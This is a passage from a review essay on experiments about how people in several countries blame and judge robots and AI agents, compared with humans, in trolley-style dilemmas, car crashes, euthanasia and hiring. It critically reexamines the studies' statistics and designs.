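In the chute story, the countries differed mainly in how they judged the human. The share who permitted him to intervene was 17 points lower in Japan than in the United States, but the share who permitted the robot to was only 4 points lower. We would expect this pattern if the Japanese were especially reluctant to let a *person* make the sacrifice. But Komatsu and colleagues did not measure relational mobility, so their explanation for that reluctance is still a guess.

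### The blame asymmetry in Japan

In the first experiment, Japanese participants blamed the human and the robot about equally for switching the train (38.3 and 36.3 points). For standing by, they gave the human 22.0 points and the robot 30.4. The difference in blame between switching and standing by was therefore about 10 points larger for the human, with an interval from just below zero to 21. Komatsu and colleagues write that this asymmetry was "clearly observed", which is a bit strong for a p-value of .06, although the difference between human and robot for standing by was significant on its own.

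The chute experiment produced an asymmetry of about 8 points across the two countries (p = .02, interval 1 to 15). Again, the difference came from how people judged standing by. These figures exclude everyone who rejected the robot as a target of judgment, and the American experiments of 2016 suggest that this exclusion affects which decision seems to produce the asymmetry.

The original American finding held up better in Japan than in the United States. The extra blame for a robot that stood by had an effect size of 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, where it was not significant on its own. The American sample was 40% smaller, so the difference may not mean much. Komatsu and colleagues found no sign that the asymmetry depended on the country, but their test was imprecise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the interval for the difference between the two countries' asymmetries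 extends about 14 points either way, which is more than the asymmetry itself. The data are much better evidence that the asymmetry exists in Japan than that it is equally large in both countries.

Malle and Scheutz also co-wrote this study, so it doesn't supply the independent replication that the American evidence lacks.

The second experiment gave some support to the popular idea that the Japanese feel closer to robots. On a 10-point scale, Japanese participants credited robots with more capacity for feeling than Americans did (3.45 and 2.17), and with more ability to think and control themselves. They also trusted the robot more, although they more often pictured it as machine-like. But none of these impressions predicted the differences between the countries in disqualification or permission. *Religiosity differently influences moral attitude for robots in the US and Japan*, by Ikari,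 Sato and colleagues, similarly found more moral care for robots in Japan among 3,781 people, but it measured concern for how people treat robots, not judgments of what robots do.

### More blame for an AI whatever it does

In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Yuyan Zhang and colleagues report three experiments with university students in China. In the first, 195 students read the trolley switch dilemma, in which either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" diverted the trolley or left it alone. The students then rated how moral, permissible, wrong and blameworthy the decision was on 100-point sliders.

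Participants rated the AI's behaviour about 9 points less moral than the human's (p = .033) and blamed the AI about 12 points more (p = .001). Ratings of permissibility and wrongness did not differ significantly. It also did not matter what the agent had decided. The AI received 46 points of blame for diverting the trolley and 42 for leaving it alone, while the human received between 31 and 32 for either.

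This is a main effect of agent type, as in the invented case B earlier, not the human-robot asymmetry. In the Japanese mine experiments, a robot could avoid the extra blame by switching the train. The Chinese students blamed the AI more for *both* decisions, so their answers aren't evidence that they wanted it to choose differently from a human. They may simply have disliked an AI being in charge of the switch. Yuyan Zhang and colleagues favour that interpretation, but it doesn't explain why the students found the AI's behaviour about as permissible as the human's.

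Any students who refused to blame a machine and set the slider to zero would have lowered the AI's average blame rating, so they can't explain the extra blame it received.

In the second experiment, 194 students judged a human or an AI in the footbridge dilemma. They rated pushing as worse than not pushing on all four measures, and whether the agent was a human or an AI made no significant difference to any of the ratings. The researchers suggest that a switch leaves people calm enough to consider whether an AI should be deciding, whereas a push provokes an emotional reaction that keeps them from considering it. They admit that this is speculation.

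The third experiment gave both dilemmas to 236 students. Yuyan Zhang and colleagues describe its results as consistent with the first two experiments, but they seem less consistent than that. The AI's extra blame in the trolley dilemma shrank from 12 points to fewer than 4, but students now rated the AI's behaviour as less permissible than the human's (50 and 59 points, p = .010), a difference that had been negligible in the first experiment. This is probably the experiment that PsyPost summarized, in which case the footbridge result it mentions is not separate evidence.

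The third experiment's blame ratings for the trolley also look fairly similar to the American ones. Students gave the human 48 points of blame for acting and 34 for doing nothing, and gave the AI 44 in both cases. The table shows the asymmetries from China and Japan side by side, with intervals calculated from the reported statistics.

| Experiment | Dilemma | Asymmetry in blame (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
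|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu and colleagues, first (Japan) | Mine, switch | 10 | 0 to 21 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second (Japan and US) | Mine, chute | 8 | 1 to 15 |
| Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, first (China) | Trolley | −5 | −20 to 10 |
| Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, third (China) | Trolley | 14 | 0 to 28 |
| Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, second (China) | Footbridge | −4 | −20 to 12 |
| Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, third (China) | Footbridge | 3 | −11 to 17 |

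The two Chinese trolley results average about 5 points, with an interval from roughly −6 to 15. That range includes both no asymmetry and one as large as in the United States. The first experiment therefore doesn't show that Chinese people dislike moral machines while Americans want them to act differently.

### Bulgaria and Germany

*Should Robots Kill?* (Hristova and Grinberg, 2015) sets its dilemma in a metal plant, where a loaded trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workers. The agent can press a button that drops a sixth worker onto the rails. In one version his body stops the trolley, and in the other he falls with a heavy container that stops it. The agent is a man called Cyril, a humanoid robot called Keido or an automated system called MARK21.

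Of the 159 people analysed, 70% said Cyril should press the button, 76% said Keido should and 80% said MARK21 should. These differences were not significant. The gap was widest when the victim's body stopped the trolley, with 57% saying Cyril should press the button and 73% saying so for each machine. Chu and Liu found a gap in the same direction for the footbridge, but this study had only about 26 people per version, so chance could easily have produced its result.

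All participants then learned that the agent had pressed the button. On a 7-point scale, they rated this less permissible for Cyril (3.7) than for either machine (4.5). They blamed Keido (2.4) somewhat less than Cyril (3.1) or MARK21 (3.0). The overall test for blame was barely significant (p = .047) and neither comparison with Keido reached significance, so the evidence that people blame a humanoid less is weak.

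This study can't test the asymmetry because no participant judged an agent that took no action. It also described the agents unequally. Cyril was given only a name, while Keido was said to live in 2050 and to think and feel like a human, and MARK21 to use the most advanced algorithms available. People may have been more willing to accept the decision from MARK21 because this description made its judgment sound reliable.

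Hristova and Grinberg's follow-up, *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* (2016), added inaction, which their earlier study had not tested. For the artificial agents, people rated the sacrifice as more permissible than standing by. They again blamed the humanoid less than the human or the automated system. The permissibility result resembles the original American claim about norms, while the blame result is a main effect in the opposite direction to the one in China.

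Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024), a German team, also found that people blamed humans more than artificial agents on average. They ran two online studies, one with four life-or-death dilemmas (491 people) and one with four dilemmas with serious but non-lethal consequences (490 people). Participants trusted the humans more despite blaming them more. They also had more trust in agents that did not act, whereas people in the American mine experiments had more trust in those who switched the train.

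In these studies, the best predictor of how much participants blamed or trusted an agent, human or artificial, was whether they agreed with its choice. This fits the view that people judge both by the same standard, although we would expect people to blame an agent less for doing what they thought was right. More religious participants also blamed both kinds of agent more, while negative attitudes towards robots predicted blame and trust only for artificial agents.

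In the smallest of the European studies, *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018), 30 students in Freiburg talked to a robotic head called Immanuel, which an experimenter secretly controlled. Immanuel told them about four robot "colleagues" and asked what each should do. One was the robot in the mine, and the other three faced everyday problems.

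| Robot's choice | Students who preferred the first option | Median blame for the first option (0–100) | Median blame for the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the mine train, or not | 24 of 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Lie to an elderly man so that he exercises, or not | 16 of 30 | 35 | 10 |
| Let a child watch a forbidden film, or not | 2 of 30 | 80 | 0 |
| Donate extra change given by mistake, or return it | 3 of 30 | 70 | 0 |

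In the mine story, 80% wanted the robot to switch the train, close to the 79% that Chen and Xie found in the United States. With only 30 students, the agreement may be due to chance. Blame did not differ significantly between switching and standing by (p = .44).

The differences for the film and the money were much clearer. Wächter and Lindner conclude that a companion robot that always maximized the overall good would attract the most blame. This conclusion depends partly on their classifying letting the child watch the film as the choice that maximizes happiness, which a utilitarian might well dispute. More importantly, no student judged a human. People would presumably also blame a human babysitter who ignored a parent's instructions, so these answers can't show that the students held robots to a special norm.

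### One war crime in three countries

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) compared 103 participants in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In the study's story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system that makes its own decisions.

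Participants in all three countries thought the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or an AI pilot carried it out. But they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, with effect sizes of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, so the average responsibility assigned to pilot and general hardly differed between the human and AI versions.

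Stuart and Kneer found the same combination in the story about polluted groundwater, and it isn't peculiar to Americans. Kneer and Christen emphasize the similarity between countries, because the effect of the pilot's type did not vary significantly between them. But for the pilot's responsibility, the effect was about twice as large in Germany as in the United States, and the test for variation was fairly close to significance (p = .088). A larger study might well find that people in all three countries shift responsibility in the same direction but by different amounts.

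The story contains no dilemma and no version in which the pilot does not act, so it does not test whether the mine asymmetry exists in Germany.

### Culture, translation or sample?

The studies in China, Bulgaria and Germany differ from the American ones in so many ways that nationality may be the least important difference. The agent was a repair robot in one country, an AI program in another and a humanoid with feelings from 2050 in a third. Appearance alone may affect the answers. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* describes Finnish research in which people considered humanoid robots' decisions less ethically sound than those of humans or traditional-looking robots. Questions about permissibility also came before the decision in Japan but after it in China and Bulgaria. The Bulgarian scale ran from "not permissible at all" to "it is mandatory",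 which mixes permission with obligation.

Only Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment and Kneer and Christen's study put the same questions to people in more than one country at about the same time. Even in these studies, the samples may not match. The Japanese participants in the chute experiment were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were crowdworkers with an average age of 37. Age probably doesn't explain the Japanese result on norms, because the crowdworkers in the first Japanese experiment had an average age of 46 and showed nearly the same gap between robot and human.

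The gender balance of the samples may also have affected the results. In Armbruster and colleagues' life-or-death dilemmas, women were less likely than men to endorse a harmful sacrifice by a human but more likely to approve of one by an artificial agent. Nearly three quarters of the Bulgarian participants were women, which could have enlarged the gap in permissibility there. About two thirds of the participants in each Japanese experiment were men, which should, if anything, have made the gap look smaller.

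A translation could create a false asymmetry only if the word for blame suited one combination of agent and decision better than the others. Japanese participants gave about 10 points less blame overall than Americans, perhaps because of the Japanese word for blame or because they avoid the end of the slider. If everyone in a country answers 10 points lower, the subtractions in the formula cancel the difference. If they squeeze all their answers into a narrower part of the slider, the asymmetry shrinks in proportion but keeps its direction.

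The Japanese gap in permission is the most plausible cultural difference so far, because it appeared in two stories and two quite different samples. The difference in disqualification is less certain, and the contrast between China and the United States could easily result from the study materials.

There is little or no comparable evidence from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Kneer and Christen note that their three countries are all educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. This lack of evidence matters most for the prediction that blame works the same way everywhere. To support that prediction, Komatsu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Barrett and colleagues as showing that reasoning about intentions is fairly stable across cultures. But the study is titled *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, and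 Kneer and Christen cite it as evidence that moral judgments differ considerably. If some societies give an agent's intentions and reasons much less weight, people there may have less cause to excuse a repairman who can't bring himself to flip the switch, and the asymmetry could disappear.

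## Does it matter what the machine looks like and seems to think?

A popular explanation for the conflicting results is that the more mind people see in a machine, the more they judge it like a human. Psychologists often divide perceived mind into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). People tend to credit machines with moderate agency and very little experience.

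Seeing more mind in a machine could make people judge it more like a human in two ways. They might blame it more on average, or their blame for its two decisions, acting and standing by, might come to follow the same pattern as their blame for a human's. Only the second change would remove the human-robot asymmetry. In the first experiment of 2016, the mechanical robot got more blame for standing by than for acting, and adding 10 points to both ratings, or doubling them, would leave that order unchanged. To explain the asymmetry, perceived mind would have to change how people weigh one decision against the other, but most of the research tests only whether it changes the amount of blame.

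### A machine called Alice

Zhang and colleagues, including Hidalgo, ran a randomized experiment on perceived mind with 625 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The machine descriptions differed in a few words that presented Alice as capable or incapable of agency and of experience. Participants judged what Alice did in nine stories, most of which Hidalgo had used before, including the one about the falling tree.

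As in Hidalgo's earlier work, the researchers estimated wrongness (*W*) from perceived harm (*H*) and perceived intention (*I*), all on scales from 0 to 1. For the machines, they kept only the terms that were significant in two versions of the analysis:

Human: *W* = 0.161 + 0.204 *H* + 0.372 *I* + 0.226 *H* × *I*

High-agency machine: *W* = 0.198 + 0.215 *H* + 0.222 *I* + 0.310 *H* × *I*

Low-agency machine: *W* = 0.198 + 0.380 *H* + 0.222 *I*

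The last term in the first two equations means that harm adds more wrongness when it seems intentional. The equation for the low-agency machine has no such term, so a given harm adds the same amount of wrongness whether or not it seems intentional.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated the average distance between the human equation and each machine equation, over all combinations of harm and intention. It was 0.030 for the high-agency machine and 0.068 for the low-agency one, or about 0.12 and 0.27 points on the participants' 5-point scale. No term involving experience was significant in both versions, so they concluded that agency makes people judge machines more like they judge humans and experience does not.

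That conclusion is less certain than the equations make it look. Zhang and colleagues report no confidence interval or test for the difference between the two distances, and the difference depends on which terms they dropped. With all the model's terms restored, higher agency reduces the distance from about 0.10 to 0.04 for machines that can supposedly feel, but leaves it at about 0.06 for machines that supposedly can't. Agency may therefore matter only in combination with experience, or the estimates may be too noisy to separate the two. This model also relies on the earlier model's "heroic assumption", because harm and intention are again participants' own ratings.

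Each story also has only one decision, so the experiment can't show whether the asymmetry shrinks as perceived agency grows.

### Robots against plain machines

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) changed only what they called the machine and did not include a human for comparison. They wrote 24 short accident reports. In one, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving a metal rod along the production line when the rod impales a car worker's shoulder. Participants read nothing about the machine's choices or abilities.

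In the first study, 145 people rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines for agency on a 7-point scale, and blamed them 0.29 points more. In the second, with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 and 0.35. These effects are small, but it is a little surprising that a label affects blame for an industrial accident at all. Perceived experience can't explain the effects, because participants thought robots and machines had almost no capacity for experience.

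Dawtry and Callan then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the first study, about half of the extra blame for robots appeared to pass through perceived agency. But this can't show that perceived agency caused the blame. Dawtry and Callan randomly assigned the label, which shows that the label raised both ratings, but they didn't randomly assign how much agency participants perceived. Some participants may have blamed the robot first and then credited it with the agency that would justify the blame. Others may be inclined to treat robots as people, which would raise both ratings.

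Dawtry and Callan did not test whether blame affects perceived mental states, which they thought unlikely because earlier research shows that perceived mental states affect blame. But *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) mentions research in which people attributed a mind and a capacity for pain to digital avatars that had come to harm, so a morally charged event can evidently change how much mind people see.

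Their third study is better evidence, because it varied the robot's abilities directly. It presented 282 people with an armed military robot whose sensors, navigation and independence from human oversight were more or less sophisticated. In the scenario, the robot opened fire during a raid, and a civilian girl died. Participants rated the more sophisticated robot 1.09 points higher for agency and blamed it 0.58 points more (*d* = 0.33).

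In the first study, each extra point of perceived agency went with 0.57 points more blame. If agency causes blame at that rate, blame should have risen by about 0.62 points in the third study, and the actual increase was very close to that. But the descriptions also changed things other than perceived mind. People may blame a robot more for killing a girl if its sensors are good enough to recognize her, just as they might expect more of a car with better brakes.

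### What the robot knows

In Stuart and Kneer's groundwater story, people blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, although they thought it knew about the pollution, and wanted to cause it, about as much as the others did. Perceived mental states therefore don't determine blame on their own. People blamed the company much like the employee. A company is a legal entity with no feelings, so people don't need to picture a humanlike mind to blame something as they would a human.

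An employee or company that didn't know about the pollution got more blame if people fell ill, which is the usual pattern for humans. The robot got less blame if people fell ill than if they didn't, whether or not it knew about the pollution, although the drop was not quite significant when it didn't know (p = .078). Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

Participants' ratings of the robot's knowledge showed a similar pattern. Those who read that the robot knew about the pollution agreed somewhat less that it knew if they also read that people fell ill (p = .053). The illness came later, so it can't have changed what the robot knew. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people blame the robot less because they think it knew less. It seems at least as likely that people were reluctant to blame the robot and adjusted their view of its mind to match. Dawtry and Callan considered this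 reverse order unlikely.

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, a follow-up by Kneer and Stuart, varied how much the robot could understand. The 347 American participants read that the robot was aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater and used it anyway. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A second version had those concepts, could hold a conversation and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions. It had learned "distress", for example, from a low battery or an overheated motor.

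Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to say it knew about the danger to health. The effect of robot version had a partial eta squared of .131 for blame and .347 for knowledge. The artificial emotions made no significant difference to either. People's judgments of how wrong it was to use the fertilizer did not differ between the three robots.

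This is the clearest evidence that a machine's apparent abilities affect how much people blame it. People generally excuse those who can't understand the danger they are creating, and a robot with no concept of human health can't understand a danger to human health. The result therefore doesn't require a special theory of machine minds, and it fits the looser version of the one-standard view. Kneer and Stuart identify the ability to reason about other minds as the threshold for blame. But they added this ability together with language and the missing concepts, so any of these could have made the difference.

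The follow-up did not reproduce the inverse outcome effect. Harm had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the robot (p = .42), whichever version they read about. It is therefore doubtful that people blame a robot *less* when it does harm. There is better evidence that harm widens the gap in blame between robot and human, because the effect of harm in the original study clearly depended on the type of agent (p < .001). The follow-up couldn't test this because it had no human agent.

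### Can a humanlike AI take the blame for a company?

Kneer and Stuart also asked about the company that owned the robot. Participants judged the company less reckless, and its decision less wrong, when the robot was one of the two more capable versions. They also tended to blame the company less (p = .055). Kneer and Stuart suggest that people shift blame from the owner to a sophisticated machine. A simpler explanation is that putting a robot in charge of fertilizer is more careless if the robot doesn't know what pollution is. In Dawtry and Callan's third study, making the robot more sophisticated had no noticeable effect on blame for the commanding officer or the operator.

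Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* looked for scapegoating more directly, using stories based on real incidents. In the first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among an AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of mind they saw in the AI, on a 7-point scale, they gave it about 4 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 fewer, though this is only a correlation.

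The second study randomly assigned 163 people to read about either an unnamed AI program or a humanlike AI. In one story, an AI decides the order in which a university's medical workers get COVID-19 vaccines. The humanlike version is Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking and has a dog. The humanlike description raised blame for the AI by 0.66 points on a 7-point scale (p = .02). This time participants rated each party separately, and blame for the others did not fall significantly and, if anything, tended to rise.

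In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100% among the parties. They gave an AI that had shown violent videos to a small child a larger share, and the company a smaller one, if the AI was called Tony, made intentional decisions and played the guitar. The reported p-values of .04 and .045 are from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about .09 for both. A one-sided test is also hard to defend for the company's share because Joo had not predicted which party would benefit, although the first study had suggested it would be the company.

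There is fair evidence that a humanlike description raises blame for an AI, but only weak evidence that it reduces blame for the company. When the shares of blame must total 100%, any increase in the AI's share has to reduce someone else's. Nguyen and colleagues' study of mock jurors has the same limitation. They also raise the opposite concern, a "moral crumple zone" in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility for what an automated system did.

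### Unsettling robots

People often feel uneasy about robots that look almost human, a reaction known as the uncanny valley. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, by Michael Laakasuo, followed up two experiments on whether this unease affects moral judgment. In those experiments, with 150 and 398 people, participants saw the face of a man, a plain robot or one of two unsettling androids next to several trolley-like dilemmas. They rated the androids' decisions as less moral than the man's or the plain robot's. In the larger experiment, whether the agent had sacrificed someone or refused to made no noticeable difference.

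Laakasuo's 2023 follow-up, which was preregistered and had 624 participants, used full-body photographs of a man and four robots, two of them unsettling. Each participant saw one agent that either always sacrificed one person to save others or always refused to, and rated how moral its decisions were on a 7-point scale.

| | Original experiments | 2023 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of appearance | Unsettling robots' decisions rated less moral | Not significant (p = .17) |
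| When the agent sacrifices someone | No sign of a different effect in the larger experiment | Unsettling robots rated less moral (p = .04) |
| When the agent refuses | No sign of a different effect in the larger experiment | Unsettling robots rated more moral (p = .02) |

The follow-up therefore replicates the original finding for sacrifices but contradicts it for refusals. Nobody had predicted this reversal, the p-values are close to the significance threshold, and the second most unsettling robot contributed more to the pattern than the most unsettling one. Laakasuo suggests that the original samples may have been too small to reveal the reversal, or that faces and whole bodies have different effects. The 2023 article also reports an experiment with 221 library visitors that found no effect, but this was a weak test because its computer-generated faces had failed to unsettle people in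 earlier research.

For sacrifices, participants rated the two unsettling robots 0.36 points lower than the man. This is the opposite of the 2015 pattern, in which people were more willing to accept a sacrifice from a robot. It also fits poorly with Chu and Liu's finding that more people wanted a robot than a human to push the man off the footbridge.

Perceived mind explains little of this. The most unsettling robot, a very lifelike android, scored nearly as high as the man on perceived mind, while the second most unsettling scored about the same as the plainer robots. Adjusting for perceived mind hardly changed the results. Adjusting for creepiness made the effect on sacrifices smaller and no longer significant, but not the effect on refusals. Participants also rated creepiness themselves, so this adjustment, like the mediation analysis, can't show what caused the effect.

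### Prediction or explanation afterwards?

Studies of existing machines also suggest that perceived agency alone doesn't determine how people judge a machine morally. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving car were both among the AI systems with the most perceived agency. Participants also rated moral agency, which combined how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how responsible it should be held. On that measure, they rated the car about the same as a chimpanzee and AlphaZero much lower, about the same as a chicken, presumably because only the car can kill people.

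In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants played a game for money with a human, a robot or a computer and then explained a disappointing payout. Participants who saw more agency in the robot attributed the result less to its decisions, while those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible.

| Source | More agency, more blame or more humanlike judgment? | The same for experience? | Did researchers vary perceived mind at random? |
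|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, but it depends on the model | Not reliably | Yes |
| Dawtry and Callan | Yes | No, but ratings were almost all at the minimum | Only agency, through labels and descriptions |
| Kneer and Stuart | Yes | No | Yes, through the robot's abilities |
| Joo, first study | Yes, weakly | Yes, more strongly | No |
| Ladak and colleagues | Yes | Yes, about equally | No |
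| *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* | No, the reverse | Yes | No |

Whether people think a machine has feelings seems to matter mainly in studies that measured this belief without manipulating it. This may be because few people say that an AI has feelings, and those who do may also treat machines as people in other ways, including by blaming them. I therefore put more weight on the experiments, which suggest that people blame a machine more when it seems better able to understand and control its actions.

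Perceived agency therefore predicts fairly well how much blame a machine gets, at least when other things are equal, but it predicts the human-robot asymmetry poorly. In 2016 people blamed both the humanoid robot and the stationary AI in much the same pattern as the human, and perceived agency would explain only the humanoid result. It doesn't explain the results from Japan either, where people saw more mind in robots than Americans did but gave at least as much extra blame to a robot that stood by. Approval of the same repair robot also fell when the story mentioned its engineers. Mentioning them might have made the robot seem less independent, but nobody measured that.

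So far, researchers have mostly used perceived mind to explain the asymmetry after seeing the results. To test the explanation properly, they would need to describe the robot in the mine story as having high or low agency, vary whether it acts, and predict beforehand how the pattern of blame will change. If high agency removed a 15-point asymmetry, about 700 readers would be enough to detect the change. If it only halved the asymmetry, the study would need about 2,700 readers, more than four times as many as Zhang and colleagues had.

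## Does the difference hold outside life-and-death dilemmas?

The mine story is an unusual basis for a general rule about machines, because somebody dies whatever the agent does, either choice is defensible, and nobody else shares the blame. Most of the harm that machines do is more ordinary, such as a crash, a biased hiring decision or an insult. In studies of such harm, people sometimes blame the machine more than they would a human and sometimes far less.

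### Cars and soldiers

Studies of car crashes have found differences in both directions. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about a crash that the victim either survived or died in. Participants consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and blame increased with the severity of the accident. Similarly, in Hidalgo and colleagues' story about the falling tree, people excused the human driver more readily.

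In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues studied cars controlled by two drivers. Participants divided the blame for a pedestrian's death between the primary and secondary drivers. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

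Both results can be true. Hong's participants compared crashes with one driver each, so in each crash they could blame only the car or only the human. In the shared car, the human and the car had both made mistakes, so participants could blame either or both.

Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the shared-control study, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, and therefore the carmakers. The conclusion about carmakers is less certain, because someone who thinks it is silly to blame software may be even more willing to blame the company that wrote it.

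In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared how people assign blame when human drivers and soldiers cause harm and when autonomous cars and robot soldiers cause the same harm. People blamed a human driver more than someone who merely used an autonomous car, and a soldier who did the harm more than one who had handed the job to a robot. They blamed the manufacturer and its executives more when the humans were less involved or knew less about the programming that led to the harm.

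This happened whether participants rated each party separately or divided up a fixed total, the only method used in several of the earlier studies. McManus and colleagues' result therefore suggests that people really do blame parties further up the chain. However, the study's main comparison is between two humans, one who drives and one who is driven, so it can't show whether people blame a car more than a driver.

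### Switching off life support

A medical dilemma resembles the mine in some ways but gives a different result. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues report eight experiments with 5,837 people in total. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will probably never regain consciousness, then either switches off his life support or leaves it on. Participants rate their moral approval of the decision on a 7-point scale.

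The table shows how much more they approved of the human's decision than of the robot's. The figures for leaving life support on in the basic story are calculated from the reported statistics.

| Experiment | Switching off or withdrawing | Leaving on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic story, English-language sample (628 people) | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.04) | About 0 |
| Basic story, Czech sample (301 people) | 0.52 (0.14 to 0.90) | About −0.2, not significant |
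| Conscious patient who asks to die (830 people across four treatments) | 0.29 (−0.11 to 0.70) | Not included |
| Highly competent doctors (from an experiment with 1,089 people) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.47 (0.24 to 0.71) |

In the basic story, the gap between approval of the human and the robot for switching off life support is fairly large, with a *d* of roughly 0.6 in the English-language sample and 0.4 in the Czech one. People approved of the human about 0.9 points more for switching it off than for leaving it on, but approved of the robot nearly equally for either decision. If people disliked robot doctors in general, they should have approved of the robot less than the human for both decisions, but they didn't.

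Here people were less willing to accept a fatal intervention from a robot than from a human, which is the opposite of the 2015 result. This also doesn't fit Sundvall and colleagues' suggestion that people punish robots especially for the worse of two decisions. Participants on the whole preferred switching life support off, yet that was the decision for which the robot lost approval.

Laakasuo and colleagues then divided the work between an adviser and a decision-maker. In a Finnish sample (285 people) and an English-language one (401), approval for switching off life support was highest when both were human. It was 0.81 and 1.04 points lower, respectively, when both were machines, and it also fell when an AI only advised a junior human physician. A larger experiment with 1,154 people tested all four combinations, and approval for switching off again fell as machines took over more of the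 process. Approval for leaving life support on did not change. Having a human make the final decision therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of people's doubts about the AI.

The evidence on the patient's autonomy is weaker. In one experiment the patient was conscious, terminally ill and unable to breathe properly, and he repeatedly asked the doctor to let him die. Depending on the version, the doctor withheld a respirator, withdrew it, gave dangerous pain relief or sedated him so that he died. People approved of the human doctor more than the machine in three cases, but not significantly more when the doctor withdrew the respirator, the case closest to Andy's story. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the difference may disappear when the patient is conscious and asks to die.

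But the interval for that case runs from slightly below zero almost to the 0.76-point gap in the basic story, and the test of whether the gap varied between the four treatments was not significant. The abstract lists lethal injection among the cases where the difference disappeared, but in the detailed results for medically assisted death, people approved of the human more. If a patient's request were enough to make a robot's decision acceptable, the difference should have disappeared there too.

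Earlier experiments on forced medication, which Laakasuo and colleagues summarize, better support the autonomy explanation. People approved about equally of a human nurse who medicated a patient by force and one who respected the patient's refusal, but they tolerated a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal. Perhaps people object more when a machine overrides somebody's wishes than when a human does. Andy's wishes are unknown, so it isn't clear whether switching off his life support overrides them.

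When the story described both doctors as precise and well regarded by colleagues, the gap between judgments of the robot and the human became small and non-significant for switching life support off, but a gap appeared for leaving it on. Laakasuo and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with one explanation of the basic result. Wrongly switching off life support is worse than wrongly leaving it on, so people who doubt a robot's prognosis may want it to leave life support on. That would explain why the gap for switching off shrank when the robot was described as competent, but not why people then judged the robot more harshly than the human for leaving life support on.

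The last experiment, with 1,097 people, had no human doctor. Participants approved of the AI's decision 0.21 points more if it used a method it could easily explain, such as a decision tree, than if it used one it couldn't, such as a deep neural network. An increase in accuracy of about 12 percentage points made up for the difference. This slightly supports Scheutz and Malle's advice that machines should communicate their justifications. But the AI only explained how it made predictions, not why it was right to let Andy die.

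Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered all eight experiments but ask readers to treat them as exploratory, because none of their hypotheses was consistently supported. The difference in how people judge machines and humans for switching off an unconscious patient's life support is solid enough to take seriously, but the conditions under which it disappears are much less certain.

### Biased managers and rude kiosks

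People usually react less strongly when a machine does something plainly wrong than when a human does. In *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 176 people in China three stories about discrimination at work. In one, a recruiter rejects experienced applicants because they didn't attend a prestigious university. In another, over 80% of the employees who lose their jobs are older than 35. In the third, most applicants for management posts are women, but only one woman gets a post. Each participant read either that a human manager was responsible or that an algorithm was.

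| Reaction (1–7) | Human | AI | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment of the decision | 5.18 | 4.68 | 0.5 |
| Moral emotion | 5.32 | 4.24 | 0.8 |
| Willingness to act against it | 5.15 | 4.00 | 0.7 |

The difference did not vary significantly between the three kinds of discrimination. It was about twice as large for emotion and action as for judgment, so people may recognize that an algorithm has discriminated and still not get very angry about it. Some of the gap in action may simply be because it's hard to think of a way to punish an algorithm.

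Hu and colleagues adapted their stories from work by Bigman and colleagues, who found that people were less outraged by gender discrimination in hiring when an algorithm was responsible. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, this was partly because people thought the algorithm had less of a motive to discriminate. In Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios, people also judged a biased human more harshly than a biased machine. An algorithm that promotes only men may have learned to do so from the decisions of prejudiced managers.

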